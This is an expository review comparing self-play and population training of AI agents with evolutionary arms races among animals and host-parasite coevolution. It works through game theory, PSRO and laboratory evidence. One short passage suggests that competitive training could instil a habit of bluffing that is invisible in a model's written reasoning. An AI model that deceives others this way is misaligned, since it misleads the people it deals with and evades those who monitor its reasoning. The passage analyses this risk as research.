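# Self-play and population training compared with evolutionary arms races among social animals

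## What self-play and evolutionary arms races are, and why they are compared

Self-play trains an artificial agent with current or past copies of itself as opponents or partners. In population training, a set of different agents train against one another, so each faces varied opponents. Researchers have used these methods to build programs that play backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft at least as well as strong human players, and more recently have applied them to language models.

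Biologists describe a similar process in nature, the evolutionary arms race, in which an adaptation on one side selects for a counter-adaptation on the other, which then selects for a further adaptation on the first. For example, faster predators favour faster prey, which in turn favour even faster predators. Among social animals, the rivals belong to the same species and often to the same group. One long-standing theory is that primates evolved their intelligence by dealing with such rivals.

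### Training by reward, alone and against others

Both kinds of training usually use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as finding a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

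A second learner complicates this, because the agent's surroundings now change while it is learning them. Self-play can avoid this problem simply by training the learner against a frozen copy of itself. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training for StarCraft II, points out that a frozen opponent is effectively part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods still work. When the learner has improved, a newer copy replaces the old opponent.

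In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against a copy of itself can go in circles. If it starts by always playing rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Training against a pool of different policies can avoid this cycle. Zhang and colleagues work through a version in which each new policy trains against the best available mixture of the policies already in the pool. The pool starts with rock, and paper joins because it beats rock. The best mixture of those two is paper alone, so scissors joins next. With all three in the pool, the best mixture plays each a third of the time. The next policy to join is that same even mixture, which no opponent can beat on average. Two players who both use it are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

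Fuller forms of population training borrow explicitly from evolution. In the one described in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), many agents learn in parallel against opponents drawn from a shared pool, preferably of similar skill. The procedure drops agents that do badly and adds altered versions of the others.

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with tree search, found that researchers use "self-play" in several senses, some of which cover tasks with only one player. The term is now used even more broadly for language models. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a single model that writes, solves and grades its own exercises, to pairs of agents with cooperating or opposed roles, and to games among several agents. A model that trains alone on its own exercises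 has no rival in the ordinary sense, so the comparison with animals concerns settings with other learners.

### Arms races and the Red Queen

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) classifies arms races by whether they are between species or within one, and independently by whether they are asymmetric or symmetric. A race is asymmetric when the two sides need different adaptations, as attacker and defender do, and symmetric when both are getting better at the same thing. Cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use are in an asymmetric race between species. Within a species, queen and worker ants are in an asymmetric race because their interests differ over which offspring the colony should invest in, while males that compete with other males are in a symmetric race. Dawkins and Krebs thought symmetric races between species were unlikely to matter much, because competing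 species tend to diverge rather than escalate.

Two copies of a network playing Go belong with the male-against-male case, because both sides are of the same species and have the same task. Agents trained as hiders and seekers are closer to the ants. Dawkins and Krebs noticed that both parties in the ant case draw on the same gene pool, and this applies even more strongly to self-play. When one network plays both sides, whatever it learns on one side is soon available to its opponent.

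Dawkins and Krebs also asked which side wins an arms race and how races end. The side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. They called this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while the fox that loses it only misses a meal. One side may drive the other extinct or reach an optimum from which the other cannot dislodge it. Both sides may settle, as flowers and bees seem to have done, or the race may cycle without end. Dawkins and Krebs expressly did not claim that most evolution is an arms race.

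The related idea of the Red Queen comes from the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen, who reported in 1973 that, within a given group of organisms, a lineage's chance of extinction stays about the same however long it has already lasted. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes this as $N(t) = N_0 e^{-\delta t}$, where $N_0$ is the initial number of species in a cohort and $\delta$ is the constant extinction rate, so half the species are gone after $\ln 2/\delta$. If adaptation makes species better at surviving, older lineages should be less likely to go extinct. Van Valen's explanation for why they aren't was that much of any species' environment consists of other species, which are also adapting. He took the name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country one must run hard just to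 stay put. Red Queen dynamics are continual adaptation just to keep one's place against others who are also adapting.

Biologists disagree about how common evolutionary arms races are. Solé considers experiments on viruses, and on water fleas and their bacterial parasites, good evidence that they occur over short timescales. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, analysed a simple evolutionary game among three species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes.

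Predators and prey can both get faster for a million years while the share of chases that end in a kill stays the same. In an even game, an agent trained by self-play against its latest copy likewise wins about half the time throughout training, so its win rate doesn't show whether it has improved. Measuring improvement requires outside opponents.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory and each tries to make the others crash. A language model wrote and edited the programs, and in every round an evolutionary search looked for one that did well against all the previous champions. The outside opponents were 294 programs written by human players. Together, the programs evolved in a single round against one opponent could beat or match 283 of the 294,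 but any one of them beat only about 28 percent. With more rounds, and so more past champions to face, the new champions became more general. Only the programs adapted; the language model supplied the mutations.

### The social intelligence hypothesis

Cuckoos and parasites are poor models of social life. The theory that deals with social life goes back mainly to *The social function of intellect* (1976), in which Humphrey asked what apes needed their intellect for. Apes reason impressively in the laboratory, but the gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food within reach, few predators, and little to do but eat, sleep and play. Even the skills that look inventive, such as fishing for termites with a stick, seemed to him to come from trial and error or from copying.

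His answer was other apes. Robinson Crusoe's island was full of practical problems, Humphrey wrote, but things became really difficult for Crusoe when Man Friday arrived. A social animal has to work out what its own behaviour will lead to and what others are likely to do. Its evidence is ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of its own actions. He compared this to chess, where stored knowledge will not carry a player through and one must look ahead along a branching tree of replies. (He also thought the comparison incomplete, since chess players only want to win, while social animals to some extent make their partners' goals their own.)

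Humphrey's account contains an arms race. If animals that outwit their fellows have more offspring, any heritable trait that helps them do so will spread, and the next generation will live among cleverer fellows. He called this a ratchet. He guessed that it would stop when settling social arguments took more time than the animals could spare.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gathered this and related work in a 1988 book and called it Machiavellian intelligence. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) explains that the idea covers grooming, friendship, alliances and making up after a fight as much as deceit, so the name is slightly misleading. The more neutral name is the social intelligence hypothesis, the claim that dealing with group members, by competition and cooperation, drove the evolution of intelligence. Byrne acknowledges that clear evidence for it has been hard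 to find.

### Why a lone learner runs out of things to learn

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind brought these strands into artificial intelligence in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They called the paper a manifesto, which is fair, since it argues from examples and reports no new experiment. It opens with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. With a second player, who puts down a white stone after each black one, it becomes a game that has occupied millions of people for millennia.

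The tasks an agent meets limit what it can learn. Researchers can build new tasks by hand, but this is slow, and Leibo and colleagues call the bottleneck "the problem problem". Interacting learners get around it because each of them is part of the others' environment. When one player finds an answer to a strategy, that strategy stops working, and its user has to look for another. The agent doesn't need to be told to explore, because it keeps doing whatever currently earns the most reward and has to try new things when the rewards change. The resulting sequence of challenges, which the learners create for one another without a designer, is called an autocurriculum.

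Each shift also requires new skills. An agent that decides to attack instead of defend must learn the series of small movements that make up a good attack, so even a short list of strategies can demand a great deal of skill. Self-play also provides about the right difficulty, because an agent can beat a copy of itself. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) note in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, a follow-up to the manifesto, that a beginner trained directly against a grandmaster would never win a game and so would never get a reward to learn from.

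Cooperation can generate an autocurriculum too. A group that shares a fishery may stop overfishing by punishing those who take too much, but this creates a new problem, because punishing is a burden that each member would rather leave to others.

Leibo and colleagues draw the parallel with animals themselves. They take the phrase "arms race" from Dawkins and Krebs, and they present Humphrey's theory as a case of an autocurriculum, in which cleverer companions create the need for still cleverer manipulation. They also acknowledge that the process may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and suspect that humans escaped this through an unusually long cultural memory.

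Go for one player is a very poor game, but the fault may lie in the game rather than in playing alone, since mathematics is a solitary task that nobody has exhausted. Leibo and colleagues could reply that somebody must still pose problems at a suitable level, and results on models that train on their own output suggest that this, or something near it, is a real constraint. Yu and colleagues found that three rounds of self-training raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, from 45.3 to 50.6, after which further rounds brought marginal gains or losses. However, they attribute this to errors accumulating in the model's self-generated answers, which is not quite the same problem as a solitary Go player running out of challenges.

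Interacting with others helps produce new experience, but not every kind of interaction does so indefinitely. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that arms races alone have produced limited innovation, and that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, experience eventually stops being new.

### What text leaves out

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text written by others. That text is full of people dealing with one another, in negotiations, lawsuits, quarrels and poker manuals, but the model takes no part in these dealings. When it predicts a negotiator's next offer, the other party in the transcript still responds to the offer the negotiator actually made. Training corrects the prediction, but a ruinous bargain has no consequences for the model. Primates, by contrast, learn social skill by taking part, and Humphrey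 remarked that most members of complex primate societies have been in the game since they were babies.

It helps to have a name for what is missing, and "interactive history" will serve. It is a working definition, not an established term. An agent has an interactive history if, in its past,

1. it acted,
2. it was rewarded according to the outcome,
3. it met others who adapted, and
4. some of those others were not copies of itself.

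"Interactive learning" is a looser term than self-play. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a paper on training language models for social tasks, defines it as learning through social conversation with other agents, but includes imitating conversations that a stronger model produced. A model that imitates transcripts is still learning from fixed text. Humphrey came closer to self-play when he called for a laboratory test of social skill. The subject would reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that kept changing, partly because of its own actions, and he suggested that its partner might be a "social robot" run by a computer.

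The conditions come apart in practice, as a rough sorting shows.

| Source of experience | Acts | Rewarded for the outcome | Others adapt | Others are not copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | no | no | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code with an automatic checker | yes | yes | no | no |
| Self-play | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Population training | yes | yes | yes | to a degree |
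| Life in a primate group | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Current language models already go beyond the top row. Reinforcement learning after pretraining has become a dominant way of specialising them, according to *PopuLoRA* (2026), which trains populations of "teacher" and "student" models together. Its populations show why the entry for population training is hedged. Each member adds a small set of weights to one shared, frozen model, so members differ from one another much less than unrelated individuals do. Self-play also needs a qualification, because a frozen copy adapts only in the sense that a newer one later replaces it.

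Competitive training might give a model something that learning from text alone does not, in particular strategic habits that work without reflection. Deception matters most here, and the evidence from primates is suggestive. Byrne describes a young monkey that sees an adult monopolising good food and screams. Its mother, who outranks the adult, rushes over and drives the adult off, leaving the food to the youngster. Byrne thinks most records of apparent plots like this one can be explained without plotting or any grasp of what others believe. The animal needs only a good memory for who is who and the ability to learn a trick quickly after it has worked by accident. This mechanism is more modest than Humphrey's chess player, and more worrying for anybody training agents by reward, because an agent would need little more than to act, be rewarded and have others around to respond.

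A pretrained model can explain a bluff, and may produce one when a prompt calls for it. A habit of bluffing, by contrast, would be a tendency that reward had strengthened because bluffing worked on others. The habit need not involve an intention the model could state, so people who read the model's written reasoning for signs of a plan might find none.

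## When competition escalates and when it goes in circles: the mathematics

A learner that keeps beating its latest opponent may be improving or going in circles, and its results against that opponent look the same either way. In escalation, later strategies beat all the earlier ones, while in cycling, old strategies return and win again. Which happens depends on the game and on the opponents the learner trains against. The mathematics is clearest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

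### Answering the latest strategy or the average

A learner that always plays the best reply to the latest strategy in rock-paper-scissors goes in circles, as in the earlier example. Fictitious play, a procedure that G. W. Brown published in 1951, differs only in that the learner picks the best reply to the average of all past strategies. Suppose the learner starts with rock and, when two replies are equally good, switches to the new one. It plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, then repeats rock, paper and scissors in runs of three. The three counts never differ by more than two, so the average approaches the Nash equilibrium of one third each, and after 300 rounds each strategy's share is within half a percentage point of it.

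The moves themselves still cycle, however. A trainer who keeps only the newest policy gets a player that always makes the same move, such as rock, and anyone who notices can beat it every time. To benefit from fictitious play, the trainer has to keep the old policies and play a mixture of them.

### Skill ratings plus a cycle

Rock-paper-scissors is all cycle, but most games also reward skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a part that depends on skill and a part that is purely cyclic. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be agent $v$'s payoff against agent $w$, for example its chance of winning minus one half. The game is symmetric if both sides have the same options, so that $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. Then

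$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w),$$

where $f$ is a skill rating and the cyclic part $c$ averages zero over all opponents, whichever agent $v$ is.

To prove this, let agent $v$'s rating $f(v)$ be its average payoff against all agents, and let $c$ be what remains of the payoff between two agents after subtracting the difference in their ratings. Averaging $c$ over all of $v$'s opponents gives $f(v) - f(v)$ plus the average rating. The average rating is zero because every win is an equal loss for the opponent, so $c$ also averages to zero.

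Suppose three strategies have ratings $s$, 0 and $-s$, and a cycle adds 1 to strategy 1's score against strategy 2, to strategy 2's score against strategy 3, and to strategy 3's score against strategy 1. Strategy 1 then scores $s + 1$ against strategy 2, and strategy 2 scores the same against strategy 3. Strategy 1 scores $2s - 1$ against strategy 3, because its rating is higher by $2s$ but the cycle subtracts 1.

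| Match | Score if $s = 1$ | Score if $s = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 against strategy 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Strategy 2 against strategy 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Strategy 1 against strategy 3 | 1 | −0.5 |

With $s = 1$ the game is a ladder. A learner that starts with strategy 3 and always picks the best reply moves to strategy 2, then to strategy 1, and stays there. With $s = 0.25$ it makes the same two moves and wins both times, but then strategy 3 beats strategy 1, so the learner returns to strategy 3. The ladder turns into a cycle when $s$ falls below 0.5. To tell which game it is in, the learner has to play its first opponent again, because each new strategy beats the one before it in both games.

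With $s = 0.25$, the Nash equilibrium plays strategies 1 and 3 with probability 5/12 each and strategy 2 with probability 2/12. Strategy 3 has the worst rating but is as useful as strategy 1, which has the best. If a trainer discarded strategy 3 because of its poor average, strategy 1 would look unbeatable until someone reinvented strategy 3.

An agent's rating, or measured skill, also depends on the population it plays against. If half of all players choose rock, and a quarter each choose paper and scissors, paper's rating is 0.25 and scissors' is −0.25, although the rules have not changed.

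Self-play assumes, as Balduzzi and colleagues put it, that a new version that beats the previous one also beats all those before it. This holds exactly under the Elo system used to rate chess players, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. In such a game, it also helps that self-play matches the learner with an opponent of similar strength. If the learner beat a much weaker opponent almost every time, its results would barely show which changes were improvements.

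### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people like to play combine skill and cycles in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the lowest and highest skill levels and wide in between.

They proved part of this for games long enough for the players to send each other messages through their moves while either of them can still win. The proof uses a set of numbered strategies. Each player uses the opening moves to encode the number of their strategy, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and looks up in a shared table which strategy is supposed to win. Both then play to bring about that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle.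 If each player can send $n$ bits, the game has a cycle of at least $2^n$ strategies, rounded down. Noughts and crosses has room for 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 strategies. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

Nobody would play these strategies, since they lose on purpose whenever the table specifies a loss. The theorem proves that enormous cycles exist, but not that a learner trying to win would run into them or that cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies.

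The evidence for this shape comes from small games such as Connect Four and Go on a 3 by 3 board. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the programs looked and including some that tried to lose. To sort the players into levels, they computed the Nash equilibrium among all of them, set aside the players included in it as the top level, and repeated this with the rest. The largest levels, which contain many styles that counter one another, were in the middle of the skill range.

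There are many ways to be fairly good at a game, and each has weaknesses that some other style can exploit. Few strategies are either nearly perfect or so bad that they lose to everyone. The numbers for noughts and crosses fit this account, since the length of cycle that the theorem guarantees shrinks rapidly as the players look further ahead. A player who has to make good moves has few moves left for anything else.

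All of these players were programs, which may not play like people. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) therefore drew on more than a billion games between people on two chess servers. They found the same shape, with the most cycling roughly where most players are rated, between 1300 and 1700. They infer that cycling stops players from improving. That is possible, but Lichess, the larger server, starts every newcomer at 1500, which alone would concentrate players near the middle.

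The evidence from StarCraft is weaker. Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 agents from the league that trained the program AlphaStar, and they acknowledge that the league helped create the shape. Later agents had trained to beat the early ones, which never had a chance to learn a defence, so the early ones look as if they were trying to lose.

Some games don't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. Cycling increases as play improves, because better players have to mix more ways of dividing the units. Czarnecki and colleagues regard Blotto as a game for theorists that people would not play for fun. But Balduzzi and colleagues mention that it is often used to model electoral competition, so it isn't obvious that contests among social animals resemble chess more than Blotto.

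### Why a population has to be large enough

A population can escape a cycle if it contains every strategy in the cycle. If it contains only rock, paper can beat every member without playing at a higher level, and the cycle continues. But none of rock, paper and scissors beats every member of a population that contains all three, so a newcomer that does must play at a higher level. Czarnecki and colleagues proved more generally that once a population contains every strategy at one level, any strategy that beats all its members belongs to a higher level.

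They also tested how large a population needs to be. Starting from the weakest players, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the real games. Above a critical size, training reached the best strategy in almost all of them. No population was large enough in a purely cyclic game, while a single agent was enough in a game with Elo ratings and no cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues found that performance in chess jumped in a similar way as population size increased.

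Nobody can calculate the critical size for a large game without searching the whole game. But a learner that starts above the widest part needs a smaller population, and Czarnecki and colleagues name imitation as one way to start there. Pretraining on text is largely imitation, so by this argument it could replace some of the competition a model would otherwise need, though only in games with the spinning-top shape.

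### Policy Space Response Oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a general procedure for building such a population, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

1. Give each player a pool containing one policy, which moves at random.
2. Simulate games between all combinations of policies in the pools, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
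3. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy is a single move, and compute a mixture of policies for each player.
4. For each player, hold the other players' mixtures fixed and train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from them.
5. Add the new policies to the pools, simulate the missing games, and go back to step 3.

The loop ends when no new policy gains anything against the mixtures, or when the computing budget runs out. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) still describes the method in essentially this way.

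Several older methods are special cases that differ only in step 3. If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy, the learner responds only to that policy and can cycle for ever. Equal weights give fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium gives the double oracle algorithm of 2003. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that researchers who simulated evolution had independently arrived at related ideas. The simulated populations cycled and lost traits that later proved useful, and archives of past individuals helped with both problems.

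In the three-strategy example, suppose the pool begins with strategy 3 and the loop uses Nash equilibria. Strategy 2 joins, then strategy 1, whether $s$ is 1 or 0.25. But the final mixture is strategy 1 alone when $s = 1$ and includes all three strategies when $s = 0.25$. The spread of the mixture therefore shows cycling that a list of victories would not. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, applied this test to populations of 21 agents. After about 115,000 steps of training in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess and Go, the equilibrium gave old and new agents nearly equal weight, so the new ones had not superseded the old. With the study's own population method, the latest agent dominated.

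The usual measure of progress in PSRO is exploitability, the total amount the players could gain by switching to their best replies. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the loop with Nash mixtures eventually reaches an equilibrium, provided that step 4 can always find an improvement when there is one. This may take a very long time, because the pool may need to include every strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, and noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently. Exploitability also may not fall with each round. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool of rock and paper yields the mixture "always paper", which is as easy to exploit as "always rock". Bighashdel and colleagues note that in the worst case exploitability rises until the final round, so a trainer who stops early may have a worse mixture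 than they started with.

Experiments suggest that keeping the pool still helps. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together at laser tag, then matched agents from different training runs that differed only in their random numbers. The agents earned 34.2 percent less than with their original partners on one map and 71.7 percent less on another, because they had learned their partners' habits as well as the game. A faster, approximate version of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5 and 15.0 percent.

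It is less clear how much the choice of mixture matters. Balduzzi and colleagues compared methods on Blotto with equal amounts of training, and the final agent from self-play did worst. But the collection of all the agents self-play had produced slightly outperformed the populations trained against equal weights or the Nash mixture, so much of the benefit in that game seems to have come from keeping the old agents. In a smooth variant of Blotto, self-play came last even with its old agents. A new method did best in both games. It trains each useful agent only against those it already beats or ties with. This pushes agents into separate niches, whereas training rock to stop losing to paper would make it more like scissors.

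### How learning resembles selection

So far the learner's resemblance to an evolving population has been loose. For simple learners there is an exact version. Biologists describe selection among competing types with the replicator equation,

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,[f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)],$$

where $x_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $f_i$ is the type's fitness and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness. Types that do better than average spread, and the others decline.

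Now take a single learner that chooses action $i$ with probability $\pi(i)$. Under a very simple rule known as Cross learning, a learner that takes an action and receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 raises that action's probability by $r$ times its distance from 1. It lowers every other action's probability by the fraction $r$. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, work out the average effect. If $E_i$ is the expected reward from action $i$, the expected change in $\pi(i)$ is

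$$\pi(i)\,\Big[E_i - \sum_j \pi(j)E_j\Big].$$

For example, suppose the learner is equally likely to choose an action with a payoff of 0.8 or one with a payoff of 0.4. Choosing the better action raises that action's probability by 0.4, and choosing the worse one lowers the better action's probability by 0.2, so the expected change is an increase of 0.1. The formula gives the same answer, 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1.

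This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares and rewards in place of fitness. One learner corresponds to a whole population, and each action it can take corresponds to a type in that population. A policy that shifts towards bluffing is like a population in which bluffers are becoming more common.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, established the link between reinforcement learning and the replicator equation, and the conditions under which it holds. The learners play the same one-move game repeatedly, choose from a fixed list of actions, and receive rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The equation describes their learning in the limit where the learning steps become infinitely small. When these conditions fail, the replicator process still affects learning, but so does what they call probability matching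 (roughly, choosing actions in proportion to their rewards instead of settling on the best one).

Like evolving populations, learners of this kind can cycle. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Under the replicator equation, both players' probabilities circle around fifty-fifty forever, and Bloembergen and colleagues found that simulated Cross learners with very small steps follow the same paths. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (2005), however, examines a different simple rule, due to Erev and Roth, under which strategies converge in such games. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compared three models of learning and evolution that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With steps of ordinary size, the models can behave in drastically different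 ways, including chaotically, even in games with two players and two actions.

The neural networks in self-play differ greatly from Cross learners. They face many situations instead of one, and adjusting a network for one situation changes what it does in others. The replicator equation also cannot introduce new types, since a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Some learning rules partly make up for this. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a form of Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, in which random exploration adds a term that acts like mutation. But that term only redistributes probability among the existing actions. The equation justifies treating reward as a kind of selection, but it gives no reason to expect open-ended arms races.

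### More players and mixed motives

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Social animals rarely play such games, because they deal with several others at once and share some interests with them.

Two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets only 1. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A player who has learned to hunt stag does badly with a partner who has learned to hunt hare. Under the replicator equation, a population in which fewer than two thirds hunt stag ends up hunting hare, so the outcome depends on where learning starts. In the prisoner's dilemma, competition settles at the only equilibrium without any improvement, and both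 players do worse than if they had cooperated.

Published accounts differ on how far PSRO's guarantees extend to such games. Bighashdel and colleagues state that with enough rounds it reaches a Nash equilibrium in any finite game. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theory concentrates on two-player zero-sum games and that its guarantees do not hold beyond them. Even if PSRO reaches an equilibrium, it may be a poor one, or not the one that a new partner has learned. Lanctot and colleagues warn of this, since each new policy trains against one particular equilibrium. The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and ten million for seven.

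The split into ratings and cycles holds more generally. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends it to all two-player games, including those where the sides have different roles, as predators and prey do, and those where their interests overlap. However, the split describes a game's structure and doesn't guarantee where learning will end up.

One response is to aim for something easier to reach than a Nash equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) modifies PSRO to look for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a common signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it, as when drivers follow traffic lights. The modified loop converges with any number of players, but they need a signal that all of them follow, and strangers may not have one.

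## Evidence from living things: arms races, cycles and the social brain

The clearest evidence of evolutionary arms races comes from bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Biologists can freeze both, then thaw them later to repeat earlier contests. They cannot do this with apes, so the evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis comes mainly from mathematical models and comparisons of brain size, and it is mixed.

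### The time-shift test

When a host and a parasite evolve together, the share of hosts that catch the infection may hardly change, just as an agent's win rate against its latest copy stays near one half. To detect the underlying changes, biologists use a time-shift test, in which parasites from one point in time are paired with hosts from their past, present and future. Researchers have run the same kind of test on robots.

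Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, explain how the test separates two processes. In arms-race dynamics, both sides keep accumulating useful mutations, so parasites do best against hosts from the past and worst against hosts from the future. In fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common. That type then becomes rarer, another takes its place, and the parasites lose their ability to infect the old one. Their success therefore rises and falls with the time between the samples. (Either process can produce Red Queen dynamics in Van Valen's sense, although some biologists use that name only for fluctuating selection.)

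The test can mislead if the samples are too close together. Gandon and colleagues work through a simple case in which hosts and parasites each come in two types, whose shares of the population rise and fall in regular cycles of length $T$. Suppose the parasites' cycle lags behind the hosts' by a fraction $L$ of a cycle. Parasites from a time $D$ later than the hosts then infect, on average, a share

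$$W(D) = \tfrac{1}{2} + k\cos\!\left[2\pi\left(L - \frac{D}{T}\right)\right]$$

of them, where $k$ depends on how large the swings are. With $k = 0.09$ and a lag of an eighth of a cycle, the formula gives these infection rates:

| Time between samples | Parasites from the hosts' past | From the same time | From the hosts' future |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of a cycle | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| Half a cycle | 44% | 56% | 44% |
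| A full cycle | 56% | 56% | 56% |

All three rows describe the same populations, but the first looks like an arms race and the last looks as if nothing had evolved.

The best-known laboratory result comes from Buckling and Rainey's 2002 study of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages from later in the experiment infected more of the bacteria from a given time than phages from that same time did, and earlier phages infected fewer. The pattern also held over longer intervals, so it is unlikely to be just part of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues consider it consistent with an arms race.

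Decaestecker and colleagues got a different result in 2007 when they revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from pond sediment laid down over about 30 years. The parasites infected water fleas from their own time better than earlier or later ones, as in the second row of the table. In the simple model, this happens only if the parasites lag their hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle, so they must have been following them closely.

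An immune system faces a similar problem within one lifetime, since it adapts to viruses that adapt in turn. Gandon and colleagues cite a man who fell ill with hepatitis C in 1977. His blood plasma from 1990 neutralised neither the 1977 virus nor the 1990 one. Plasma from a year later neutralised the 1990 virus but still not the 1977 one.

### Why escalation slows down

Some laboratory arms races end quickly because one side wins. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes early experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli* and phage, the viruses that infect it. They went through between half a cycle and one and a half cycles of defence and counter-defence before the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome.

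The arms race between *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage lasts longer, but it slows down too. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that escalation is typical of short experiments and weakens in longer ones. They attribute this to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist, since bacteria that resist many phages and phages that infect many bacteria do worse in other ways. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that some populations contained phages that could infect every host and bacteria that could resist every phage. Because these types were present but did not take over, a lack of useful mutations is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

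If the burden of resistance is the reason, food should make a difference, because well-fed bacteria can bear that burden more easily. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested this with six communities in a rich medium and six in a medium with a tenth of the nutrients. They moved each community to fresh medium every two days, twelve times in total, then tested 120 phages against 120 bacteria from each community, or 14,400 combinations. They found an arms race in five of the six rich communities but in only two of the six poor ones. In three other poor communities, resistance and infectivity changed over time in no particular direction.

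Rich medium also supports larger populations, so bacteria and phages meet more often and resistance is more useful. This may contribute to the shift, along with the smaller fitness loss from resistance. In a mathematical model, Lopez Pascua and colleagues found that either effect could produce the shift.

The form that coevolution takes also depends on which part of the bacterium a phage attaches to. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes an experiment on six phages of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Some of the phages attach to pili, hair-like structures that the bacterium uses to move. A bacterium can escape these phages by growing fewer pili, but then it moves less well. These phages produced fluctuating selection, while phages that attach to molecules in the outer membrane produced arms races.

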